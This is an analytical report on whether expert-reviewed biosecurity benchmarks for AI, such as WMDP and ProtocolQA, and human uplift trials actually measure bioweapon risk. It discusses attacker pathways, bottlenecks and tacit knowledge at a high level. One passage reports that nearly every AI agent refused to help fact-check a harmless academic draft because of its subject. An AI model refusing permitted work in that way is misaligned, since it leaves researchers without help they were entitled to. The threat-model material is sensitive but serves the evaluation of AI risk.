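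One way to check a multiple-choice test is to show a model only the answer options. If it still does much better than guessing, the options must contain clues. *Deep Ignorance* describes such a check on the biology section of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could have dangerous uses. Experts supplied the section's 1,273 questions. Three models saw only the options, and all three chose the right answer on the same 405 questions, or 32%. If each model had guessed independently among four options, all three would have been right on only about 20.

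A model that used these clues to answer all 405 questions correctly and guessed on the other 868 would score about 49%, almost twice what it would score by guessing alone. Correct answers to some of the 405 may reflect real knowledge, because a biologist could also reject an option that is false whatever the question. But the reviewers did not think they were approving a test of the ability to pick out the one true statement.

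*Deep Ignorance* kept the other 868 questions as a more robust test. It also tested models without showing them the answer options together, by checking which option each model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question.

| Training data | Robust multiple choice | Options not shown |
|---|---|---|
| All documents | 43% | 36% |
| Documents on dangerous biology removed | 35% | 24% |

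Guessing would score about 25% in either format. The filtered model therefore showed no sign of relevant knowledge without the options, but scored ten points above guessing with them. The remaining 868 questions may still contain clues, or partial knowledge may help a model eliminate wrong answers. These were small models, and the gap could be quite different in a leading one.

Even the order of the options can change a model's answers. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) tested a commercial model that gives a probability for each option without writing any text. When the researchers rotated the options, the model changed its answer on 37% of WMDP's cybersecurity questions, and repeated runs with identical wording showed that most of these changes were not random variation. Averaging the model's probabilities over the rotations raised its accuracy by 3.8 percentage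 points. Because this is an unusual kind of model, the 37% figure is weak evidence about chatbots, but any developer could run the same check in an afternoon.

WMDP remains in use despite these problems. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, four models scored between 78% and 86% on WMDP's biology section. Ho and Berg think many of the benchmark's questions resemble a science quiz, possibly because its designers also wanted to help researchers remove hazardous knowledge from models. A quiz may suit that purpose. On Messick's view, the problem arises only when someone interprets the score as a measure of practical ability.

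Some biology tests are less vulnerable to shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored similarly on the two versions of SecureBio's virology test, which is much stronger evidence against shortcuts than a reviewer's opinion that the original questions had none.

### ProtocolQA and its planted errors

ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests from FutureHouse. Its designers inserted errors into published laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment), and the model has to work out what is wrong. Biologists could easily agree that the questions are relevant to troubleshooting, since a person would need to understand the experiment to answer them.

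A bread recipe shows how a model could pass a test without the capability it is meant to measure. Suppose the original says to dissolve yeast in water at 38°C, and a tester changes this to 90°C. A baker notices the error because water that hot kills yeast. Someone who has memorised the recipe notices because the number is different, and might have no idea why it matters. A third person might notice only that 90°C looks out of place beside the other temperatures. All three get the same mark, but only the baker could help if the dough failed to rise for some other reason.

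Ho and Berg also object that artificial errors may not resemble the ones people make in real laboratories. They add that the original protocols are public, so an attacker could look up the correct version, and it is unclear what help the test represents.

Batalis, a biochemist who studies AI and biology, writes in *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026) that finding errors added to published protocols is not direct evidence that a model can help someone troubleshoot a failed experiment. The two skills may overlap, but in a real failure the written protocol may be correct and the fault may lie in a contaminated ingredient, a broken instrument or something the experimenter forgot to mention. The model would have to ask about these things, and a test question that contains all the necessary information gives it no reason to ask.

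Developers could separate some of these explanations with control questions:

- Give the model protocols with no inserted error. If it confidently reports one anyway, some of its correct answers may be lucky.
- Change a published protocol in a way that makes no practical difference. A model that relies on memory may report the change as an error.
- Describe only the failed result, and supply further details when the model asks for them.

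This would require experts who know which changes are harmless. They would design an experiment on the model, which is much more informative than rating the finished questions.

### Does it help to remove the options?

Batalis uses a geography question to explain why format matters. Many people can't name the capital of Laos from memory, but could easily choose Vientiane from a list that also contains London, Paris and Rome. The two versions provide different kinds of evidence about what a person knows.

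OpenAI's short-answer test of faulty procedures is a version of ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice section of LAB-Bench, with the answer options removed. According to Ho and Berg, leading models had largely saturated the LAB-Bench sections that developers commonly used by June 2025. Yet OpenAI reported in 2026 that a newer model, GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 43.8% on the short-answer version, below an expert baseline of 54%. The two results involve different models and scoring methods, but the choice of format affects whether a model looks better or worse than an expert.

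Removing the answer options prevents a model from eliminating wrong ones and removes most clues in the wording, but the model may still remember the published protocol. It can also add an irrelevant difficulty, since a correct answer in an unexpected form may get no credit. For this reason, Desai and colleagues excluded from their main analysis four benchmarks that asked for free responses but required an exact match to the answer key. Model rankings on these benchmarks agreed poorly with those from an earlier project, probably because the two projects prompted the models differently, though only three models appeared in both.

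Shortcuts make high scores harder to interpret than low ones. Ho and Berg consider a low score on these benchmarks a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, but a high score "highly ambiguous". A low score is a good sign only if the testers made a serious effort to get the model's best performance, because a refusal or a formatting problem can also produce one.

### What item response theory adds

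Item response theory is a way to learn about questions from the answers people or models give, without reading the questions. Educational testers have used it for decades. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) explains how to apply it to AI. In a common version, the probability that a model answers correctly is

*P* = 1 / [1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))].

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty. Multiple-choice tests often need another term for lucky guesses. Researchers record which models answered which questions correctly, then use a computer to find the values of *θ*, *b* and *a* that best fit those results.

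Take two models with abilities of 3 and 4:

| Question | Difficulty (*b*) | Discrimination (*a*) | Weaker model's chance | Stronger model's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too easy | 0 | 2 | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
| Well matched | 3.5 | 2 | 27% | 73% |
| Too hard | 8 | 2 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Poorly discriminating | 3.5 | 0.2 | 48% | 52% |

Of the four questions, only the well-matched one does much to distinguish the two models. An expert might approve all four, and could not reliably tell from reading them which one that is. The question about the backwards gel hasn't changed since biologists wrote it, but it became useless for comparing leading models once all of them could answer it.

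*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, applies the method to biology tests. It combines the statistics with a classification of the tasks to find out what AI can do now that it could not do before. Many of the tasks no longer provided useful information, but a set of harder ones still distinguished between the models. Recent improvements were concentrated in difficult tasks theorised to be relevant to real-world risks.

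An overall score can hide such improvements. Suppose that every current model correctly answers the same 80 of a test's 100 questions, and that the best score on the other 20 rises from five to ten with a new model. The total rises from 85% to 90%, which looks like a small gain on a nearly saturated test, but the score has doubled on the questions that still distinguish between models. A developer who reports only the total could miss this doubling, which is the most important part of the result.

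A small set of well-chosen questions can also replace a much larger one. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and reports that 1–3% of the questions were enough to predict the models' performance. Developers could therefore use scarce expert time to check a small number of informative questions very thoroughly.

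A question that every model passes may still be worth keeping because it adds to the evidence that they all have the relevant knowledge, even though it can't be used to rank them. That evidence matters more than the ranking to a developer trying to rule out a capability.

The statistics also cannot show which ability a test measures. Desai and colleagues used a simple form of item response theory to compare pairs of benchmarks, and found that for knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, a single ability predicted models' answers about as well as two. A biology test could therefore fit the equation very well even if it measures general ability. RAND's finding that models have improved on difficult tasks comes from the data, but the claim that these tasks are relevant to real risks depends on the theory behind the classification.

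The method also makes assumptions that AI tests may violate. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that the method treats questions as independent once ability is taken into account. TroubleshootingBench has three questions on each procedure, so a model that knows one procedure well may get all three right. Analysing its 156 questions as separate pieces of evidence would make the results look more precise than they are.

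Item response theory is useful for deciding which questions experts should look at again. If stronger models fail a question more often than weaker ones, its discrimination is negative, and the answer key may be wrong. If a question hardly separates strong models from weak ones, it may be ambiguous or depend on a different skill. Experts can then look for the cause of these results, which is easier than predicting from a question's wording alone how a model will respond.

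## Can experts tell which skills would matter in a real attack?

A virologist who calls a test question "real virology" is comparing it with the work of virology laboratories. Whether the skill would help an attacker is a separate judgement that depends on facts the question doesn't contain: who the attacker is, what they are trying to do, and where they would otherwise fail.

### Actor, pathway and bottleneck

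*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises test designers to begin with the decision the test will inform, then describe the attackers, and only then choose which skills to test. In its main example, an official deciding whether to allow an AI system's release fears that software developers at critical infrastructure sites will attack their own employers. Researching a target from outside is a standard part of hacking, so a specialist could fairly approve questions about it. But an insider already knows the network, so they would gain little from help with that research and more from help with moving between machines unnoticed. The same research could matter a great deal to a criminal gang on another continent.

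The difference can be large, as an invented example shows. Suppose an attack has four steps, and the attacker can attempt each one only after completing the one before. If the chances of completing each step once it is reached are 90%, 50%, 10% and 40%, they multiply to a 1.8% chance of completing all four.

| Help from an AI model | Step A | Step B | Step C | Step D | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
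| None | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.8% |
| Makes step A certain | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.0% |
| Raises step C to 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 9.0% |

Step C is the bottleneck, since perfect help with step A raises the overall chance of success by only a ninth, while imperfect help with step C multiplies it by five. A panel could correctly rate questions about both steps as relevant to the attack without its ratings reflecting this difference. Which skills matter also depends on the attacker. Someone who already has a 0.5 chance of succeeding at step C gains nothing from a model that raises novices' chance to 0.5.

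Real attackers can also try again or take another route. A person with a 10% chance of completing a step on each attempt has a 65% chance of completing it at least once in ten independent attempts. If a route without step C had a 5% chance of success, a sensible attacker would take it. An AI model that doubled the chance of completing step C would then make no difference, because the original route's chance of success would only rise from 1.8% to 3.6%, which is still below 5%.

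There may also be no single bottleneck. Righetti interviewed biology and biosecurity experts for the research organisation GovAI (*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, 2025). Many of them compared the obstacles to slices of Swiss cheese, each of which has holes and stops only some attackers. In the example above, doubling the chance of success at both B and C would quadruple the overall chance, but a panel that rates one skill at a time cannot express that combined effect.

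CSIS wants evaluators to specify what each kind of attacker already has and which obstacles would remain with AI help. A model that explains uranium enrichment doesn't provide the uranium or the centrifuges, so the explanation would be far more useful to a state with a nuclear industry than to an individual.

### Who has the necessary knowledge?

Righetti estimates the yearly chance that one person, or a group of up to five, starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. The calculation has six inputs:

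- the number of people with each level of training
- the share of them who could make the virus in a laboratory
- the share whom the authorities would stop
- the share who would try
- the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does.

A laboratory virologist is well placed to judge how hard it is to make a virus, but has no special knowledge of how many people want to commit mass murder or how often the police catch them.

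| What someone has to judge | Who is likely to know most | What limits their knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| How hard the laboratory work is | Laboratory scientists | They work with trained colleagues and may have forgotten what beginners find hard |
| How weapons projects go wrong | Historians of weapons programmes | They have few cases, mostly of large state programmes from decades ago |
| Who wants to attack, and with what resources | Intelligence analysts | They can seldom publish their evidence, and some attackers escape their notice |
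| Who would get caught | Police, customs officers and other security officials | They know much more about the people they caught than about those they missed |

These groups can reach different conclusions from the same facts. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*, written around 2009, reports that intelligence estimates appeared to agree that terrorists would face fewer hurdles in acquiring and spreading deadly pathogens than in building an improvised nuclear bomb. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies the history of biological weapons at George Mason University, thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons misleads people. In an interview for Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says that analysts see that the equipment for making biological weapons is commercially available and wrongly infer that the weapons are easy to make.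 Outsiders can't tell how much the intelligence estimates relied on that inference, because only their conclusion is public.

Experts on attacks also get very little feedback. A biologist who predicts the result of an experiment may find out within weeks whether the prediction was right, but someone who estimates the risk of a catastrophic attack may never find out whether the estimate was reasonable. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. A decade without such an epidemic is likely either way: the chance is 97% on the lower estimate and 86% on the higher. It would take almost 250 years without such an epidemic for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by 20 to one.

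Righetti describes a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. No outcome could have proved a single forecast of 50% wrong. Righetti also cites two researchers who used similar models of nuclear terrorism and came to vastly different conclusions.

These judgements, like test questions, are hard to check because they involve hazardous information. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* describes a trade-off in which a test that follows a particular threat more closely is more informative, but there is also a stronger reason to keep it private. Similarly, a detailed account of where attackers fail would help attackers as well as reviewers.

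AI models can refuse to help even with harmless academic work. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) draws on hundreds of papers to examine how far biosecurity tests are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner asked AI agents to fact-check a draft, but nearly every model refused part of the work because of its subject, so Turner finished the checking by hand.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

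Experts disagree sharply about how much tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing, protects against biological attacks. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* explains that AI changes a great deal if the hard part of making a weapon is finding information, but can contribute less if the hard part is carrying out procedures that depend on feel, judgement and years of practice.

Ouagrham-Gormley believes that tacit knowledge is a major barrier to making biological weapons. Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which draws on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, concludes that lack of specialised knowledge is the greatest obstacle. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet institute that designed an anthrax weapon and sent samples and extensive protocols to a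 factory in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years to produce the weapon, and its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the site took a further three years of experiments, and the result still differed from the original.

On this view, the missing knowledge is spread among many people. Individuals have skills they may not be aware of, and some knowledge exists only in a team or in an organisation's habits. Even detailed instructions from a chatbot are only words, and a novice can't tell which of them are wrong. Ouagrham-Gormley also objects to assessments that look only at pathogen design, because later stages need different skills and a project has to fit all the stages together.

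Other research supports parts of this argument. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production facility in Kazakhstan, also concludes that money, recipes and equipment were not enough. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* cites interviews with a civilian research group whose best-known experiment was slow and difficult to repeat, even for virologists familiar with the system.

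The Soviet case is weaker evidence about an individual with an AI model. The Soviet Union wanted weapons for military use, so some of what its factory staff found difficult may not matter to an attacker with a smaller aim. The staff also had no AI model to ask when something went wrong, though Ouagrham-Gormley would doubt that a model could have replaced the visiting scientists.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that relying on tacit knowledge gives developers a false sense of security. They divide tacit knowledge into smaller abilities, many of which they think an AI model can explain in words. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) describes their main example, the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who had no real scientific training but learned from the internet how to build a bomb. Brent and McKelvey consider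 building the bomb more complex than routine laboratory work with animal viruses.

Breivik's bomb shows that one determined person can learn difficult practical work alone, but a single success can't show how many others tried and failed. Bomb-making also doesn't involve living organisms, whose unpredictability and sensitivity to handling Ouagrham-Gormley considers decisive.

In October 2026, SecureBio scientists made a more limited argument in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues). They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices but deny that the simplest path to misuse requires it. They arrange laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without, while following a procedure reliably and recognising common failures take weeks to months. Diagnosing an undocumented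 failure takes years. They argue that grouping all these skills under one name makes the barrier look higher than it is.

They cite the 131,500 biology and biomedical degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter an annual competition to engineer biological systems, as evidence that the basic skills are within reach. Most of these people probably had teachers, working laboratories and legal supplies, so the figures are weak evidence of how quickly someone could learn alone and in secret. But many people already have such skills, so an attacker may not be a novice, and a test that measures only how much novices are helped could miss the more likely threat.

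The two sides are partly discussing different attacks. Ouagrham-Gormley has whole weapons programmes in mind, while Jia and colleagues are concerned with the simplest path, which they can't safely describe in enough detail to prove their case in public. Revill and Jefferson, who fall between the two sides, think information technology has eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge but not others.

### How the dispute changes a panel's verdict

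Suppose a developer asks a panel whether a written test of laboratory troubleshooting is relevant to biological attacks. The members may agree on every detail of the biology and still interpret the results differently.

| What a panel member believes | What a high score would mean | What a low score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge is a major barrier, and written advice can't replace it (close to Ouagrham-Gormley's view) | Little added danger | Little reassurance beyond what the barrier already gives |
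| It is a major barrier, and AI can lower it (the hypothesis behind OpenAI's tests) | A serious warning | Considerable reassurance |
| The simplest path needs only basic skills (the view of Jia and colleagues) | A warning mainly about more difficult paths | Little reassurance, because the simplest path would remain open |

The verdict could therefore depend on who is chosen for the panel, because the relevance index would be measuring the members' opinion of tacit knowledge. If eight out of ten members hold the first view and vote against the test's questions, while the other two approve them, each question gets an index of 0.20. If the split were reversed, the same questions would get 0.80.

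Some panels may not discuss tacit knowledge at all. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* reviewed what policy analysts had written about synthetic biology and found very few mentions of it. One of those mentions was a prediction that synthetic biology would eliminate the need for tacit knowledge. A panel made up mainly of people who expect this would probably treat laboratory skill as a temporary inconvenience.

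### How accurate are the experts?

Researchers can check experts' predictions about AI models and laboratory work, but not their forecasts of very rare attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the largest study of expert views on AI and biological weapons, surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in only one. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks, and 78% had a doctorate. The institute's summary of the experts has no category specific to intelligence or the history of weapons programmes.

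The institute asked experts and superforecasters to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how various AI capabilities would change it. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's test of laboratory troubleshooting. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

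Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a TIME article reprinted by WISH Pittsburgh. By April 2025, the institute and SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team. The institute thought models had probably also reached another capability in the survey, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

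This was a large error about AI progress, but someone who misjudges when a model will pass a test can still be right about what would follow. The study's other results give better reasons to doubt that the experts could judge the consequences. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, slightly below their median if AI matched the virologists on a written test. The small difference could be noise, but one would expect the first figure to be much higher, because making the virus is much closer to an attack than answering questions about experiments.

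The forecasts also don't show that the virology score itself would cause the extra risk. If AI matched the virologists by early 2026, it would probably have improved at many other things too, and the experts may have had those improvements in mind.

A second survey tested forecasts of what people would achieve with AI. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a laboratory trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran with novices in 2025. The figures are the median forecasts of how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

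| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but made the worst predictions. None of the 17 was among the 15 most accurate forecasters, who were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. The virologists may have overestimated beginners because they no longer find the tasks difficult. The differences between the groups are uncertain because there were so few virologists and only one trial, though the order of the groups held in more than three-quarters of the samples that Parry and colleagues drew from the data.

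Experts underestimated AI's test scores in one survey and overestimated its practical help in the other. The trial somewhat supports the view that hands-on work is a serious barrier, since very few novices succeeded. But they had only eight weeks and minimal instruction, and a determined attacker could spend longer.

The surveys' estimates of the risk itself also conflict. If the first group's forecasts had described how experts would react, the median should have risen to about 1.5% once AI reached the level of a virologist. Parry and colleagues surveyed a different group after that had happened and again found a median of 0.3% for 2028, even though their definition of an outbreak also included those that caused $1 trillion in damage. The second group may have been more sceptical to begin with, or may not have known about the virology result. Either way, a developer should be cautious about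 using the first survey to convert a test score into a level of risk.

### Why rely on experts anyway?

Nobody can ethically run an experiment on whether an AI model helps people commit mass murder. Researchers can test people on harmless laboratory tasks, but these leave out most of what an attacker would have to do, including avoiding the police. SecureBio points out that even a real attack might not settle the question, because investigators would have to work out whether the attacker would have succeeded without AI. The first attackers to use AI may well be people who could almost have managed without it. A great many people could also die while researchers waited for such evidence.

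A developer that releases a model without estimating the threat has in effect assumed that the threat is acceptable. A structured threat model at least makes such assumptions visible. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) objects to relying on assessments that lack theoretical validity or rigour, but it recommends more precise threat models and better experiments.

Righetti's calculation shows the value and limits of this approach. One scenario assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning an attack. The estimated yearly chance of an individual or very small group causing an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to about 1%. The 90% ranges are very wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% before the change and from 0.15% to 13% after it. Part of the increase comes from assuming that more graduates would try, and no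 test of an AI model can check that assumption about human motives.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's report and gave their own figures. The experts' median was 0.1% and the superforecasters' was 0.6%. These are reassuringly close, but the report's numbers may have influenced them.

### Better ways to review threat relevance

Developers could start by giving reviewers an outline of the attack that specifies the attacker, the broad stages, and what the attacker already has at each stage. Reviewers could then judge how much a model would change the attacker's chances, instead of voting on whether a question is "relevant". For each question, they would estimate how many of 100 people with the attacker's background would get past the stage with the internet alone, and how many would with a model that can answer questions like it. A reviewer who answers 10 and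 12 thinks the skill barely matters, even if the question is an excellent test of virology, whereas answers of 10 and 50 point to a possible bottleneck.

A mixed panel could divide the work. Virologists can explain what goes wrong in a laboratory, historians can say which problems stopped past programmes, and security officials can judge what would attract attention. Parry and colleagues' results suggest that superforecasters should help turn these judgements into probabilities. Every member needs to see the whole pathway, though, because a specialist who sees only one stage may not notice that an attacker could bypass it.

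Some of this review could happen inside government, where panel members with security clearance could see both the test questions and intelligence about real attackers. CSIS recommends that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation work with other agencies, national laboratories and independent experts to develop tests for particular kinds of attacker. The tests would compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. Members of a closed panel can still share a mistaken assumption, and outsiders couldn't point it out. The panel should therefore include people from both sides of the tacit knowledge dispute, and publish its members' fields and the range of their estimates even if it can't publish the pathway.

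The panel should also record disagreement. If half its members think a skill would make no difference and the other half think it would multiply an attacker's chances by five, the average estimate is a threefold increase, which nobody on the panel believes. As with relevance ratings, members should submit their estimates before any discussion. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the range of risk forecasts narrowed considerably after people saw both the trial results and each other's predictions, so it is impossible to tell how much of the new agreement came from the evidence rather than conformity.

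Dissenting members could also state what would change their minds. Ouagrham-Gormley wants researchers to observe what scientists can do with AI tools in real experiments, and where they get stuck. A good test of Jia and colleagues' position would be to watch beginners learn harmless procedures without a supervisor, over months instead of weeks.

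## Do expert-approved tests predict what people can do with AI help?

There is too little evidence to say, because answering the question requires trials with human participants, and researchers have run only a handful in biology. A laboratory trial can supply the criterion evidence that an expert panel can't, because whether cells grow or die doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the test questions. Other trials depend more on expert opinion, since their outcome is a score on an expert-written test or an expert's grade for a written plan.

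### Novices taking the tests

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had 57 novices attempt questions from eight biology tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between having AI models and only the internet. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one coding task, either with or without AI. The longest tasks took up to 13 hours.

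Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but they label this an odds-ratio interval, and a ratio of odds is somewhat larger than a ratio of percentages. On the virology test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, above the expert virologists' 22%.

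AI made no clear difference on one of the eight tests, a long virology design task, where novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the main scientific paper on the method, and they suspect that this removed the need to search for it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret.

The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49% alone, while novices using them scored 25%.

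The fourfold gain is weak evidence of practical ability, because it is a gain in scores on expert-written tests, and it is unclear whether those scores predict it. Participants can copy a model's answers, so models that do well on a test should raise novices' scores on it. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Their trial shows that novices can get good answers from a model, but not that they could use those answers in practice.

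### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the Active Site trial, whose results virologists had predicted badly. In the trial, 153 people, mostly undergraduates and all with at most two weeks of relevant experience, worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

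Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells, and measuring RNA. Together they model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether participants completed cell culture, cloning and virus production.

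| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Cell culture alone | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | *P* = 0.059, just short of significance |
| A typical task of this kind | Estimated from all five tasks | Estimated from all five tasks | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

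So few people finished the core tasks that the main comparison is almost uninformative. Hong and colleagues therefore added an analysis that pooled all five tasks and predicted the effect of AI on a similar task, giving the estimate of 1.42. Because they chose this analysis after the trial, it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

An interval from 0.74 to 2.62 is wide. If 20 out of 100 novices could complete a task with the internet alone, the interval is compatible with 15 to 52 completing it with AI. Hong and colleagues estimate about an 85% chance that AI helps at all. These results don't show that AI made no difference, but they make a gain as large as the one Zhang and colleagues found on written tests look unlikely for laboratory tasks with these models.

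The AI group had a higher success rate on every task except cloning, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the advantage in cell culture was significant (80% against 63%). The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI may have helped people get further even when they didn't finish a task.

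In the cloning task, participants had to work out which pieces of DNA and which chemicals to use. The models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner but was no more likely to request the right ones.

The trial used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

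Another trial, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had more successes to compare but only ten participants. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked laboratory employees who had never done this kind of work to put a gene into harmless bacteria and get the bacteria to produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five participants could use the internet, and the other five could use both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. The work took about three days, and everyone could try twice.

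On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the AI group completed all three days. After two attempts, the totals were three and four, a ratio of 1.33 with a rough 95% interval from 0.6 to 3. If AI had made no difference, the AI group would still have had at least four of the seven successes half the time by chance. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which may have narrowed the difference.

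Even a laboratory result depends on what the researchers count as success. The Los Alamos participants passed each daily check mainly by growing bacteria, but when staff later tested the samples for proinsulin, they found it in only two from the internet group and three from the AI group. One person in each group had passed every daily check without making proinsulin.

### Plans that experts grade

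AI developers usually test whether a model helps people make plans, and these tests take days instead of months. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one such trial by Anthropic and no human trials of any kind by six other developers. Anthropic's trial, which tested Claude Opus 4, is the one Ho and Berg criticised for its unpublished rubric. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

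Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a trial with more highly trained participants. Biologists with doctoral-level training but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for making a virus. The virus was difficult to make, but scientists had already published how they made it. Twelve participants used the model and six had only the internet. The rubric had 96 points and listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

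Published readings of Anthropic's chart of average scores put the AI group at 0.64 of the available points and the internet group at 0.37, though *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the card, puts the internet group at 0.27. The AI group did better on either reading, and Anthropic calls the difference significant. But Anthropic doesn't give an interval in its written results, and one or two unusually good or bad protocols could greatly change the average of a group of six.

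The AI group's protocols still had an average of 4.3 critical failures, and the best had two, so according to the rubric every one of them would have failed. A higher score means only that a protocol is closer to working. It is hard to say how much closer, because two mistakes that an experienced colleague would spot immediately could matter less than one misconception that nobody notices.

Nobody tried the protocols in a laboratory, so the outcome of this trial is itself an expert judgement. Someone had to decide which mistakes were fatal and how many points each step was worth. Anthropic doesn't say who wrote the rubric or who applied it. If those people had the same blind spots as the people who set the written biology tests, the trial and the tests could agree and both be wrong.

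In another trial of Mythos Preview, ten biologists with access to the model planned a catastrophic attack, and several outside experts graded the plans. There were no plans written without the model for comparison, so the graders had to estimate how much it had helped. They judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

Anthropic's later trials have the same weakness. For Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described in June 2026, five teams of three planned an attack and rated the model's help themselves. They rated it moderate to high at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

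The same card describes a defensive exercise in which pairs, each with a biologist and an expert in using AI models, planned how to protect crops from an engineered plant disease. Two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist outscored all three pairs with a plant disease specialist. Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out the plant disease specialists' advantage. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 in September, the pairs with a plant disease specialist scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart.

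There were only six pairs in June and five in September, so a small change in the ranking is not surprising. More importantly, every pair had an AI model, so the exercise cannot show that the generalists would have been behind without one. The June graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, rather than 16 hours, but this too is an expert's guess, and nobody tested it. In an outside review of the September findings, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to expand its human trials.

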